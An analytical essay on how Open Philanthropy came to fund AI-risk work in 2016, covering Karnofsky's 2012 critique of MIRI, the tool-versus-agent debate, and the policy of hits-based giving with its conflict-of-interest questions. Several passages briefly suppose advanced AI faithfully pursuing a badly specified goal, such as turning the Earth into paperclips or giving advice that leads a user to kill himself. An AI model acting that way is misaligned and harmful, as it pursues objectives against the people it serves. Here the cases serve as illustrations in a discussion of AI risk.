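# Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision to prioritise AI risk and its first technical grants

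## Open Philanthropy before 2016 and its director's change of mind

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is an American grantmaking organisation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 it made the potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) a major priority. That August it gave $5,555,550 to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose research Open Philanthropy's reviewers had judged unimpressive. In 2017 it gave MIRI another $3.75 million. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, had held a very different view in 2012, when he told MIRI's supporters publicly and at length that withholding money from the institute would probably serve its mission better than donating.

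### The funder and the people who decided

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that ordinary donors could rely on. They looked for programmes that were proven, cost-effective and able to use more money. That standard excluded most research, most political work and nearly all work on catastrophes that had not yet happened. In September 2011 they announced GiveWell Labs, which would consider any giving opportunity in any sector. GiveWell Labs later became the Open Philanthropy Project, and as late as 2015 some people working on its grants still had GiveWell job titles.

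Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, paid for the grants, while Open Philanthropy's staff looked for them, investigated them and wrote up the reasons. To "recommend" a grant meant to advise Good Ventures to pay it. Staff could commit to recommending a grant before its details were final. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), they told the institute around May of that year that they planned to recommend at least $1 million, so that it could plan its review of proposals.

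A focus area was a cause that Open Philanthropy had chosen for sustained grantmaking. Staff picked focus areas by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others already do) and tractability (whether useful work is possible). Neglectedness mattered because an extra dollar usually goes further where few people are spending. Between 2013 and 2015 these criteria led staff to farm animal welfare, biosecurity, immigration policy and land use reform, among others. AI risk did well on importance, but it was becoming less neglected while they studied it. Open Philanthropy's 2015 write-up, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put MIRI's contributions for 2014 at $1,237,557 and the yearly budget of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million, and Elon Musk had just promised the field $10 million.

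In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (September 2016), the main source for how his views changed, Karnofsky also explained his personal influence on these choices. He wrote that this kind of philanthropy depends on judgment calls, and that Open Philanthropy had deliberately designed its process to give major weight to a few individuals, including him. He compared it to a hedge fund or a venture capital firm, where a change in how the leadership sees the world changes the investments.

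Two others, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey, mattered most on AI. Both came from the Future of Humanity Institute. Beckstead took part in the decisions on the first AI grant and led Open Philanthropy's work on grants to the effective altruism community (people who try to use evidence and argument to do as much good as possible). Dewey surveyed the field for Open Philanthropy in 2015 and then became its programme officer for AI risk. For technical judgment, the staff relied on four technical advisers, all machine-learning researchers: Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. In 2015 Amodei worked at Baidu's AI laboratory in Silicon Valley, and Steinhardt was still a doctoral student at Stanford.

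MIRI, a nonprofit founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, does mathematical research meant to make smarter-than-human AI turn out well. Its best-known figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had argued for years that such AI would be dangerous by default.

The value alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system's objectives match what people actually want. The worry is more that a clever machine would pursue a flawed goal to the letter than that it would misread its instructions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a factory AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which turns the Earth into paperclips.

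| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2012 | Karnofsky publishes his critique of MIRI, then still the Singularity Institute |
| July 2012 | Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, publishes his reply |
| 2013 | Karnofsky moves to San Francisco; in October he, Amodei and Steinhardt question MIRI about its strategy |
| January 2014 | Karnofsky's team begins a "shallow investigation" of AI risk |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
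| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute holds a conference on AI in Puerto Rico |
| March 2015 | Open Philanthropy names AI risk a priority within its work on global catastrophes |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy publishes its first AI grant, $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute |
| May 2016 | Karnofsky argues publicly that AI risk is an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy |
| August 2016 | Grants to the Center for Human-Compatible AI ($5,555,550) and MIRI ($500,000) |
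| September 2016 | Karnofsky publishes the account of his changed views |
| 2017 | A further $3.75 million to MIRI |

### The 2012 critique of MIRI

Karnofsky heard about AI risk in the year he started GiveWell, from people who would later belong to the effective altruism community. He never thought the subject absurd. In a 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion". He added that he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for a donor.

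For several years Karnofsky kept out of the argument itself because he felt unqualified. He was influenced instead by the fact that people with relevant expertise did not seem to support MIRI. In an exchange between Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major MIRI donor, tried to answer this concern. He passed on a remark by Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI, that anyone building AI should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Tallinn also conceded that nobody could say how useful safety tools designed so early would be. Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his issue, and that he thought some of the work resembled designing Facebook before the internet existed.

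In May 2012 Karnofsky published his objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on Less Wrong, the forum where MIRI's supporters gathered. MIRI was then aiming for a "Friendly" AI, meaning one whose goals are compatible with what humans want, and for a theory that would let someone prove an AI Friendly before switching it on. Karnofsky thought this plan was dangerous. Even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof, he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90%. He argued that a complicated plan that nobody can test by trial and error usually fails somewhere. The proof could contain a mistake or use the wrong definition of safety, or the AI's picture of the world could be faulty in a way that shows only after it has acted.

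His best-known objection concerned the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user the result, its likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps is a tool because it scores the routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to you. Nothing in the program rewards it for getting you to take that route, so it has no incentive to mislead you. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all software, and could therefore build even a very powerful AI as a tool. Such a tool could then help people work out how to make a safe agent, and much of MIRI's theory would become unnecessary. He also thought MIRI made matters worse by assuming that powerful AI would be an agent, which drew attention towards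 the riskier design.

He anticipated the objection that someone would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to do that would be unlikely to slow down to apply MIRI's theory, so the remedy would be security against such people. This is a fair point against MIRI's theory, but the objection still applies to the tool proposal, because if agents give their builders an advantage over tools, the safety of tools won't protect people for long.

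Karnofsky also doubted MIRI's whole scenario, which in his view required a sudden jump to general AI, without a period in which steadily improving narrow systems first changed the world and made earlier theory obsolete. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant.

The second half of the critique was about the organisation, including its lack of endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no public statement from either man backing MIRI's specific claims, and both seemed to him to disagree with them. He thought claims this large should have won better support if they were well argued. He also thought the group talked a great deal about rationality, avoided tests of its own ability, and spent much of its time on blogging and community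 events. In 2009 a thief had taken $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Some supporters made a shorter case for giving, which skipped all this. They argued that MIRI's goal is so important that even a tiny chance of success makes it the best charity there is. The expected good is *p* × *V*, where *p* is the chance that a donation makes the difference and *V* is the value at stake. If *V* covers everyone who might ever live, the product can beat any ordinary charity even when *p* is almost zero. Such arguments are nicknamed Pascal's Mugging, after a hypothetical mugger who uses no weapon and instead promises ever larger rewards. Karnofsky rejected the argument. In 2011 he had written on GiveWell's blog that a huge estimate based on thin evidence is more likely to reflect an error than an extraordinarily good charity, so donors should adjust it towards what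 projects normally achieve. MIRI's leaders also rejected the argument, because they wanted support from people who thought their reasoning was good.

He still called reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) a fairly promising field for philanthropy. He advised donors who cared about it to set money aside in a fund until better organisations appeared.

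### MIRI's replies

Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's critique before it was published and conceded that its complaints were either correct, especially about MIRI's past competence, or wrong but not yet answered by MIRI in clear writing. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he said that comprehensive changes were under way. In July, Muehlhauser (2012) published his main answer, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, and added in the discussion below it that MIRI was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit its statements. He denied that MIRI had tied itself to one design. He argued that a team of Friendly AI specialists exists partly to work out which lines of research future developments will make obsolete, and that tool AI is one of the possibilities such a team should assess. Karnofsky replied that an institute with a broader mission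 has to meet a higher standard. Outsiders can check whether an institute delivers one specific theory, he argued, but if it promises to do whatever reduces the risk, a donor has to trust its people, and he did not yet have grounds to.

Yudkowsky replied separately to the tool proposal in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He mainly questioned what the step "show the user the result" would involve for a machine much cleverer than the user. Karnofsky had sketched a program that scores every possible action and reports the highest-scoring one. Yudkowsky argued that this left four parts unexplained: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, searching an enormous space of plans without trying them all, and explaining the chosen plan. Explaining the plan is hard enough alone. The chess computer Deep Blue can recommend a pawn move, but its reason is a tree of billions of positions.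 An AI might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could check that the protein folds as promised. If the designers then tell the program to prefer plans that people can understand and predict accurately, they have again given it a goal that can go wrong. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a sick man asks for the cheapest way to be rid of his disease, the machine truthfully tells him that he will die of it, and he kills himself. The machine's prediction was accurate and the cost was zero.

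Yudkowsky also disputed that tools are the natural form of software. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without asking the user, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. We overlook such programs because they don't consult us. The two men were partly addressing different questions. Karnofsky claimed that nearly any program *can* run as a tool, while Yudkowsky's examples concern what people choose to do when consulting a human is slow or expensive. Both may be right, in which case the important question is about incentives, which neither discussed at length.

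Karnofsky and Yudkowsky continued the argument in the comments, turning to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Karnofsky proposed having such a system compute its best policy and print it in readable form. People could then question it about the policy's effects and adjust the program until the policy looked safe. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI's goals refer only to its own stream of sensory data. Nobody knew how to make it aim at something in the outside world, so the policy it printed could not be one for achieving what the user wanted. The objection is strong against AIXI but weaker against tools in general.

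Yudkowsky questioned the 90% figure, asking how anyone could know in advance that every careful person would miss something. He argued that human values are complicated, but not infinitely so. Karnofsky had admitted that he had no tight argument for the number.

### What the silence of experts was worth

In 2016, Karnofsky said his objections to MIRI had rested on an assumption that the more important a topic is, the more likely some community has deep, recognisable expertise in it. For AI risk, he took that community to be computer scientists. Because they did not endorse MIRI, he presumed they had strong counterarguments that they were not bothering to state. The tool/agent distinction was his best guess at the counterargument, and he had become more confident in it because friends in technical jobs found the tool idea intuitive.

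By Bayes' rule, experts' silence counts against an idea only to the extent that they would be more likely to stay silent if the idea were bad than if it were good. As an invented example, if a good idea about AI would win visible expert support 80% of the time and a bad one almost never would, silence multiplies the odds against the idea by about five. If experts would say nothing about 95% of the time in either case, silence hardly changes the odds. Between 2012 and 2015, Karnofsky in effect revised his estimate of how often a good idea of this kind would meet with silence.

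Karnofsky began to change his mind when he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. He gathered that most of their colleagues had no interest in MIRI's topics or avoided them for fear of looking unserious, without necessarily having a concrete reason to dismiss them. That October he took Amodei and Steinhardt to a meeting with MIRI to find out who was doing what. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is the transcript.

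In *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), the transcript of a discussion on 16 January 2014, Karnofsky still argued that the line between extinction and other global catastrophes matters little. Yudkowsky objected that a 90% chance of losing the whole future is ninety times as bad as a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic, but said that he saw existential risks "as really low probabilities in general". He later named this conversation as one that changed his view of how staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute reason. They expected to give positive reasons for probabilities of at least 1%, or at least 10%, rather than appeal to infinitesimal chances.

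That same month his team began its shallow investigation, a brief look at a cause to decide whether it deserves a longer one. The team wanted to know why mainstream researchers had engaged so little with AI risk, and published notes from interviews with three senior computer scientists: Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University. In June Karnofsky wrote that researchers might have "justified confidence that action is not needed now", but he guessed that they were failing to act where action could help.

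*Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book, describes how an AI far cleverer than people might come to control the future. Karnofsky called its reception the most dramatic update of all. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought its message was much the same as what MIRI had been saying for years without success, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it, but it drew a great deal of favourable attention. Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not convince him, and none of the AI researchers among the critics argued along the lines of his tool/agent distinction. Friends told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, so those colleagues could hardly have had rebuttals all along.

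His team suspended the investigation when it learned that the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group in Boston, was preparing a conference on the same subject. The conference took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and an open letter followed, signed by prominent machine-learning researchers among others. Karnofsky thought the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom. But he concluded from the conference, including reports from people who attended, that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist. By early 2015 he regarded value misalignment as a real risk.

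It was still unclear whether the cause needed Open Philanthropy's money, because the attention that had persuaded its director might have persuaded other funders too, and the cause would then no longer be neglected. Musk's $10 million went to the Future of Life Institute, which called for research proposals on keeping AI safe and beneficial and heard from nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy judged that good proposals would go unfunded and added $1,186,000, so that the institute could support 37 projects.

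Over the same year, Dewey's survey of the field and a new view of how soon very powerful AI might arrive made the cause even more appealing.

He gradually became less convinced of his old objection about tools. As he learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, he came to think that it might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. The tool idea had also relied on people being able to see how a system reaches its results, and deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, made this very hard. Still, in 2015 Open Philanthropy listed among the uncertainties that advanced tools might come before agents and change the situation, and referred readers to the 2012 critique.

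A slower change lay behind these. In 2007 Karnofsky had believed that good ideas come from trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting. He thought reasoning alone was unreliable, and MIRI had little else. He began to doubt this view as he read the history of philanthropy and science. His team looked over 100 claimed philanthropic successes and found more impressive ones than he expected, many of them achieved with little feedback and close to the original plan. Bell Labs and the American defence research agency DARPA had also produced great value by making risky bets on distant goals. He still thought feedback very helpful, but no longer thought it necessary. This made possible Open Philanthropy's policy of hits-based giving, which accepts frequent failure for the sake of a few very large successes.

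### How well the new inference holds up

Karnofsky came to believe instead that no field, academic or otherwise, could be considered expert on the risks from advanced AI. The questions mix technical and social matters, correspond to no near-term problem, and belong to no branch of computer science. If so, computer scientists' silence on these risks is about as informative as that of any other busy people. He therefore decided to spend more time than before on ideas that sounded important and strange, and to require less proof that they lacked support because people had not engaged with them.

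Karnofsky's reasoning is basically sound. Experts may ignore a claim because they have rejected it or because they have not considered it, and asking them why is a good way to tell which. Physicists ignore inventors of perpetual motion machines, but they can explain why in a sentence. Karnofsky had only a second-hand impression, from friends in machine learning, that their colleagues were largely uninterested in the risks of AI and that many points in Bostrom's book were new to them.

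The staff also reported fairly extensive attempts to find sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for, including approaches to senior computer scientists. They considered an Edge.org debate about Bostrom's book representative of the critics' arguments, and found it largely unconvincing. They agreed with Russell that many critics argued against the wrong concern, such as machines with hostile emotions, and overlooked machines that faithfully pursue a badly specified goal.

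One weakness of this approach was that, with no experts to rely on, Open Philanthropy's own staff and advisers had to judge the critics' arguments. The people they heard from were also not a random sample. The Future of Life Institute organised the conference because it was already worried about AI, and Russell, one of the three scientists whose interviews Open Philanthropy published, sat on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

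Open Philanthropy's treatment of the open letter is harder to defend. It reasoned that if the signatories meant to support research on loss of control, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, they had signed without engaging with the question, which was also a reason for concern and for investing in preparation. But evidence cannot raise your confidence in a claim if you would have counted either result in its favour. The letter could show that the subject had become respectable and that people risked less by speaking up about it. It could not also show that experts agreed, or that they had not thought about the question.

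Discounting the silence as evidence against the risk did not provide evidence for it, so a positive case was still needed. In 2015 the staff thought that extreme uncertainty, together with plausible scenarios and very large potential losses, favoured preparing. This differed from the "even a tiny chance" argument addressed in the 2012 critique because Karnofsky by now believed that the chance was not tiny. The staff also drew on a survey in which many AI researchers gave a 10% chance of human-level machines within ten years, though that figure concerns when such machines would arrive, not whether they would do harm.

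The new inference is also limited to the problem, which belonged to no field. It does not extend to MIRI's papers, which were mathematics, because there are people whose job is to judge mathematics. If they looked at the papers and were unimpressed, a lack of engagement could not explain their reaction.

### Was it the company he kept?

By 2016 Karnofsky was living in the same house as Beckstead, who had much stronger connections to the effective altruism community than he did. Karnofsky raised this himself, writing that his changing social circle was a factor in his change of mind, "though a relatively minor one". His other housemates sympathised with the community but were not closely tied to it. Outside the house, he had little social contact with its members, though a fair amount of professional contact.

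The wider staff had more ties than he did. Open Philanthropy disclosed many connections to the people involved in the 2015 grants competition. Dewey, who helped administer it, was a friend and former colleague of Beckstead. Five applicants had worked at or been associated with the Future of Humanity Institute, where Beckstead was still a research associate, and two proposals came on behalf of a charity of which Beckstead was a trustee. MIRI submitted two proposals. Its former director, Muehlhauser, was by then a research analyst at GiveWell, and its current director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts. One applicant was also a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. In the 2013 strategy meeting, Muehlhauser had described Christiano, later one of the technical advisers, as developing mathematics that came out of a MIRI workshop.

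The timing is evidence against explaining Karnofsky's change of mind simply by social influence. He had known these people since 2007. He enjoyed their blogs and style of argument from the start and attended their conferences, but he distrusted his own liking for them, because he suspected that he and they overrated whatever could be said in a certain kind of language. After five years of contact, he wrote the 2012 critique. What changed after that was mainly his experience of people outside the circle, especially their reaction to Bostrom's book, which he had predicted wrongly. Some of the record also dates from before the decision, so it does not depend on his memory in 2016. This includes his June 2014 remark that he guessed inaction rather than justified confidence.

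The people around Karnofsky did influence what he paid attention to. He came across the idea through this community, and GiveWell first looked at MIRI partly because GiveWell's audience kept asking about it. Without those questions, he might have seen *Superintelligence* as just another book about the future.

It also shaped how much he trusted the arguments, so "relatively minor" understates its influence unless the phrase refers only to friends and housemates. In his 2016 account, Karnofsky said he had become more inclined to believe that arguments associated with effective altruists had been carefully thought through, and gave this as one reason for taking AI risk more seriously. One of the biggest reasons he gave for thinking better of the community was that it had seen AI risk early. He said his changes of mind had driven one another. This creates a risk of counting the same evidence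 twice. The success of Bostrom's book is good evidence that experts had no ready rebuttal, but it is double counted if it raises one's opinion of the community and that higher opinion then adds weight to the community's view of AI.

He had other reasons for his higher opinion, which make the problem less serious. When his team applied the three tests to many causes, farm animal welfare and biosecurity also did well, and effective altruists had been enthusiastic about both. He had been impressed by the reasoning of people such as the researcher Carl Shulman, and thought that MIRI had become better run. But the team included members of the community, so even the agreement on causes was not wholly independent.

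Only people with no stake in the community could have provided an outside check, and Karnofsky had come to expect less from them. He had earlier thought that closer study would move him towards the opinions of people with strong conventional achievements. It moved him the other way, and he explained this by saying that such people, including successful machine-learning researchers, were often too busy to think carefully about long-term risks. That may well have been true in 2016, but it also let him explain an accomplished outsider's disagreement without concluding that the outsider was right.

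## Hits-based giving and its rules for backing projects likely to fail

In April 2016 Karnofsky turned his new tolerance for unproven and unpopular ideas into a policy, which he published on Open Philanthropy's blog a month before he argued publicly for AI risk as a cause. He wrote that the funder would support work more than 90% likely to fail, as long as its expected value was high enough. A grant's expected value is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability.

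Karnofsky illustrated the policy with two hypothetical grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He considered them equally promising because each would prevent 500 deaths on average, so the policy doesn't favour risk for its own sake. Most other funders he had met felt strongly either that philanthropy should take big risks or that it should pay for what reliably works. He thought Open Philanthropy might be unusual in having no preference.

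### How many long shots a funder needs

Anyone who makes only the second grant will probably prevent no deaths. The policy is easier to accept for a funder that makes many such grants. Karnofsky's post doesn't include this calculation, but if each grant has a 10% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that *n* grants all fail is 0.9ⁿ. Ten grants therefore have about a 65% chance of at least one success, and raising that to 95% takes 29 grants, or $29 million.

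It matters a lot whether the grants succeed or fail independently. Suppose all the grants rest on one assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true, and each grant has a 20% chance of success if it is true and none if it is false. Each grant still has a 10% chance overall and the same expected value as before. But the chance of at least one success in ten falls to about 45%, and no number of grants can raise it above 50%. Grants on AI risk are partly like this, because they all assume that advanced AI could be dangerous and that early work can make it less so. Making many of them protects a funder against a weak team or a failed project, but not against being wrong about the cause. Open Philanthropy's work on other causes, such as biosecurity and farm animal welfare, protected it against that.

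### Why high-risk grants might do better

Karnofsky gave three reasons to expect that high-risk grants would often come out ahead, and the first was the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farm yields in poor countries, which many people regard as the start of the Green Revolution and credit with saving over a billion people from starvation. The journalist Jonathan Eig describes Katharine McCormick as the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent heavily on long-term legal projects whose success nobody could predict, and the political scientist Steven Teles argues that these projects profoundly changed the American legal profession. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good. He thought one such success would make up for many similar projects that failed.

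One objection to Karnofsky's examples is survivorship bias. We remember the Green Revolution and forget the failures, so we can't judge from a list of successes how often risky grants succeed. Karnofsky raised this objection in a footnote and replied that his examples did not come from a huge pool, since each donor would probably have been on a fairly short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issue.

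The reply deals with only part of the problem, because each donor on a short list may have backed many projects that came to nothing. The pill's success is also the reason we look at donors interested in contraception. Karnofsky's team at Open Philanthropy knew that such material was one-sided. In the team's earlier survey, *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, the reviewer of a casebook of 100 high-achieving foundation projects complained that the book did not compare successes with failures.

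A better defence is that the largest hits are so large that the number of failures hardly matters. Alexander Berger, a co-founder of the organisation, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that well-studied health programmes can save a life for around $5,000. At that price, saving the billion lives credited to the Green Revolution would cost $5 trillion. Even if the Rockefeller Foundation deserves credit for only a thousandth of those lives, its research did as much good as $5 billion spent on today's best health charities. This argument justifies funding the Green Revolution, but it gives a funder little help in finding the next such success.

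The second reason was comparative advantage. Philanthropists have less money than governments or investors, but they don't need to make a profit or justify their work to a wide audience. They can therefore fund ideas that are new, that will take decades, or that only a specialist would recognise as important. This seems right to me as a description of what foundations *can* do.

 It doesn't show that the risks pay off.

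The third was the similarity to venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for many failed companies. Karnofsky referred to *Black Swan Farming*, a 2012 essay by the investor Paul Graham. Venture investors and philanthropists both divide a fixed sum among projects with very different outcomes, and philanthropists have more freedom because they don't need a return. But a funder may never learn whether a grant reduced the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen, while a venture investor eventually finds out what each company was worth. A failed grant can also do harm, whereas investors in a failed company lose no more than they put in.

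### What Karnofsky stopped requiring

For hits-based giving, Karnofsky rejected any ordinary rule of careful giving that would rule out the biggest successes imaginable, even if the rule was sensible elsewhere. He therefore dropped the requirement for strong evidence. Such evidence takes sustained work and money to gather, so others have usually already explored and funded the ideas that have it. Research and political advocacy are also hard to test in advance. Nor did he require that a grant be likely to succeed, because a funder usually needs strong evidence to be confident of a large effect.

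He still wanted to know what experts thought, and considered it a bad sign if none of them agreed with him. When experts disagreed with each other, he thought a funder should learn enough to side with particular ones. Open Philanthropy did this later that year when it funded MIRI against the judgement of most of its reviewers. He was also willing to take controversial positions. The pill was highly controversial when McCormick paid for the research, and he thought this was why governments and other funders had neglected it.

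He also did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He worried that staff would think ahead to the public write-up and avoid grants that were hard to explain. His example was macroeconomic stabilisation, the attempt to limit recessions and inflation, which he thought was neglected partly because it was so hard to summarise. Open Philanthropy therefore had staff recommend a grant in an internal document, and other staff turned it into something suitable for the public after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

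Most of the safeguards Karnofsky put in place of these rules concern the people making the judgement. Staff were to understand a cause deeply, or form a high-trust relationship with someone who did. Decisions were to involve few people, because compromises among many tend to be defensible but rarely extraordinary. Every grant needed approval from Karnofsky and Tuna, who questioned staff closely at first and less as trust grew. Open Philanthropy preferred to give strong leaders money with few conditions. Staff were also to know the other funders in a field, because if a grant would suit one of them, Open Philanthropy might only be paying a little sooner, or paying for something that funder had rejected for good reasons.

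For the grant itself, he proposed looking at the best and worst plausible cases. The worst case shows how cautious to be, and the best case stands in for importance. This risks the "even a tiny chance" reasoning he had rejected in 2012, because a best case measures the stakes but not the probability of success. Tractability is supposed to account for that probability, but for a project with little evidence behind it, judging tractability again depends on staff judgement.

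### Telling a good bet from an overconfident one

Karnofsky admitted that his ideal grant would look bad to most people. They would see speculation, thin evidence and a closed circle of like-minded friends, and he accepted that they might sometimes be right. Even if the best grants tend to look strange, most strange-looking grants may not be good. Suppose that 10 of a hypothetical 1,000 proposals would become hits, and that 9 of those look strange, as do 500 of the other 990. Fewer than 2% of the strange-looking proposals would then be hits, so the approach depends on whether the staff can pick them out.

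He offered three signs that distinguish a hits-based approach from arrogance: admitting uncertainty, working hard to understand the case against an idea, and treating people honestly and decently. Outsiders can observe these to some extent, and a funder that lacks them deserves suspicion. But a funder that shows all three can still be wrong, so they are better evidence of its conduct than of its judgement.

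Karnofsky promised to share the main pros and cons of each decision, the premises behind it and the process, so that readers would know what further work might settle the matter. He did not claim that they could check the judgement for themselves, and he wrote that the write-ups would not always give readers who did not already trust Open Philanthropy enough reason to do so. He saw this as a reason to aim the work more at major philanthropists, who have time to look into things, than at individual donors.

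The choice of specialist then matters a great deal. Karnofsky's example was criminal justice reform, where he wanted one programme officer to largely determine the strategy. One outside critic later argued, in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, that some of the resulting grants were comparatively poor. When the funder hired the officer, it noted that she was probably less quantitatively inclined than most GiveWell employees and called this a minor concern. In hindsight, the critic thought it plausible that this had contributed to the weaker grants.

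### When friends advise on grants

Karnofsky also chose not to put very high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. If he asked friends not to advise him or apply for money, he would lose some of the people whose opinions he valued most. He considered that loss unacceptable because a few projects might account for most of the good Open Philanthropy did.

He acknowledged that such ties greatly increased the risk of bias, and listed precautions. Staff were to tell decision-makers about their connections, look for the best counterarguments, understand the main issues themselves, ask how their relationships might be distorting their view, and get input from colleagues without such ties. These precautions are sensible, but his argument is a better reason to listen to friends than to let someone decide on a friend's grant, because a person can suggest an idea and leave the decision to somebody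 else. That may be hard to arrange in a small organisation, where the person who knows the field best often has friends in it.

Open Philanthropy once gave readers a further check by publishing many of these relationships, including the long list for the 2015 grants competition. In August 2017 staff edited Karnofsky's post to note that they no longer wrote publicly about personal relationships with partner organisations. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, they also removed most of the old disclosures from the website, keeping a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that were important to the basic case for a grant. They cited the privacy of staff and grantees and a changed view of what was important to share.

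Privacy is a fair concern, particularly for grantees who never chose to make their friendships public. But the change came after Karnofsky had told readers that bias was a serious risk and that the written case for a grant might not persuade them. When Open Philanthropy disclosed its relationships with the 2017 grant to the AI laboratory OpenAI, readers could judge how far friendship might explain the decision. Without such disclosures, they could no longer do so.

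The internal controls are now more formal than those Karnofsky described. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, anyone who investigates grants must keep a list of relevant relationships and financial interests and update it at least once a year. The policy covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors. The legal team reviews the list and can recommend telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. Karnofsky had resisted recusal as a general rule for his friends, but it is now one of the remedies for staff. The organisation also discourages staff from joining the boards of grantees.

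### Attempts to measure the hit rate

Measuring how often hits-based giving succeeds would answer many of these doubts, and Peter Wildeford proposed a way to do it in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016). He found hits-based giving plausible but worried that, with poor selection, it could amount to giving at random. He suggested taking the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, finding their greatest successes and dividing the benefit by everything the foundations had spent. This would have met the survivorship objection, because the total would include money spent on failures. He offered $1,500 to anyone who did the analysis well.

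By March 2017 he had a volunteer, had raised the payment to $2,000, and had a more detailed plan to compare five large aid funders that took risks with five that preferred proven programmes. He and a colleague would rank 40 of the funders' grants without knowing which funder had made them. In August 2017 he reported that the study of the top foundations was not feasible in its current form. Most foundations had no public digital grant records, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000.

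Open Philanthropy had expected to publish an in-depth review of each grant's performance, but at about the same time it replaced this plan with informal calls with grantees about every six months (Davis, 2018, *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*). If a grant was unlikely to succeed from the start, its failure is weak evidence that making it was a mistake.

This is correct for a single grant, and evidence builds up slowly even over several. Suppose staff believe each grant has a 10% chance of success when the true figure is 5%, so the grants are worth half as much as they think. Ten failures in a row would happen about 35% of the time at 10% and 60% of the time at 5%, so even that record would shift the odds between the two by a factor of less than two. But this is a reason to pool the results of many grants, which requires keeping track of each one.

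Some grants did have clear results. Morgan Davis reported that a programme to help 150 Haitian farmers find seasonal work in the United States had placed only 58, and Open Philanthropy did not renew it. Campaigns against battery cages for hens, which the funder supported with $3 million, won pledges from over 200 American companies. The Department of Agriculture estimated that these would affect around 225 million hens. Davis added that some early pledges came before the funding and might have made much or all of this inevitable, so it is unclear how much credit the funder can take.

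By April 2019 Karnofsky (2019) saw "hints of impact" in criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, and wanted to develop a more rigorous way to evaluate impact. That July Berger published *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, the closest the funder itself has come to an unfavourable verdict. He looked at grants meant to help people living today, in areas such as criminal justice, immigration, land use and scientific research. They had produced fewer hits than expected, and many risked doing less good per dollar than GiveWell's recommended charities, which had turned out to be better than expected. The comparison did not cover AI risk, where nobody has a similar measure of success.

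The funder has much better data on the narrower question of whether its staff can predict what will happen after a grant. Staff can attach forecasts to their internal write-ups, as they did for the Berkeley centre in 2016, and later score them as true or false. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) analysed the results. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 were ready to score and 743 had been scored true or false.

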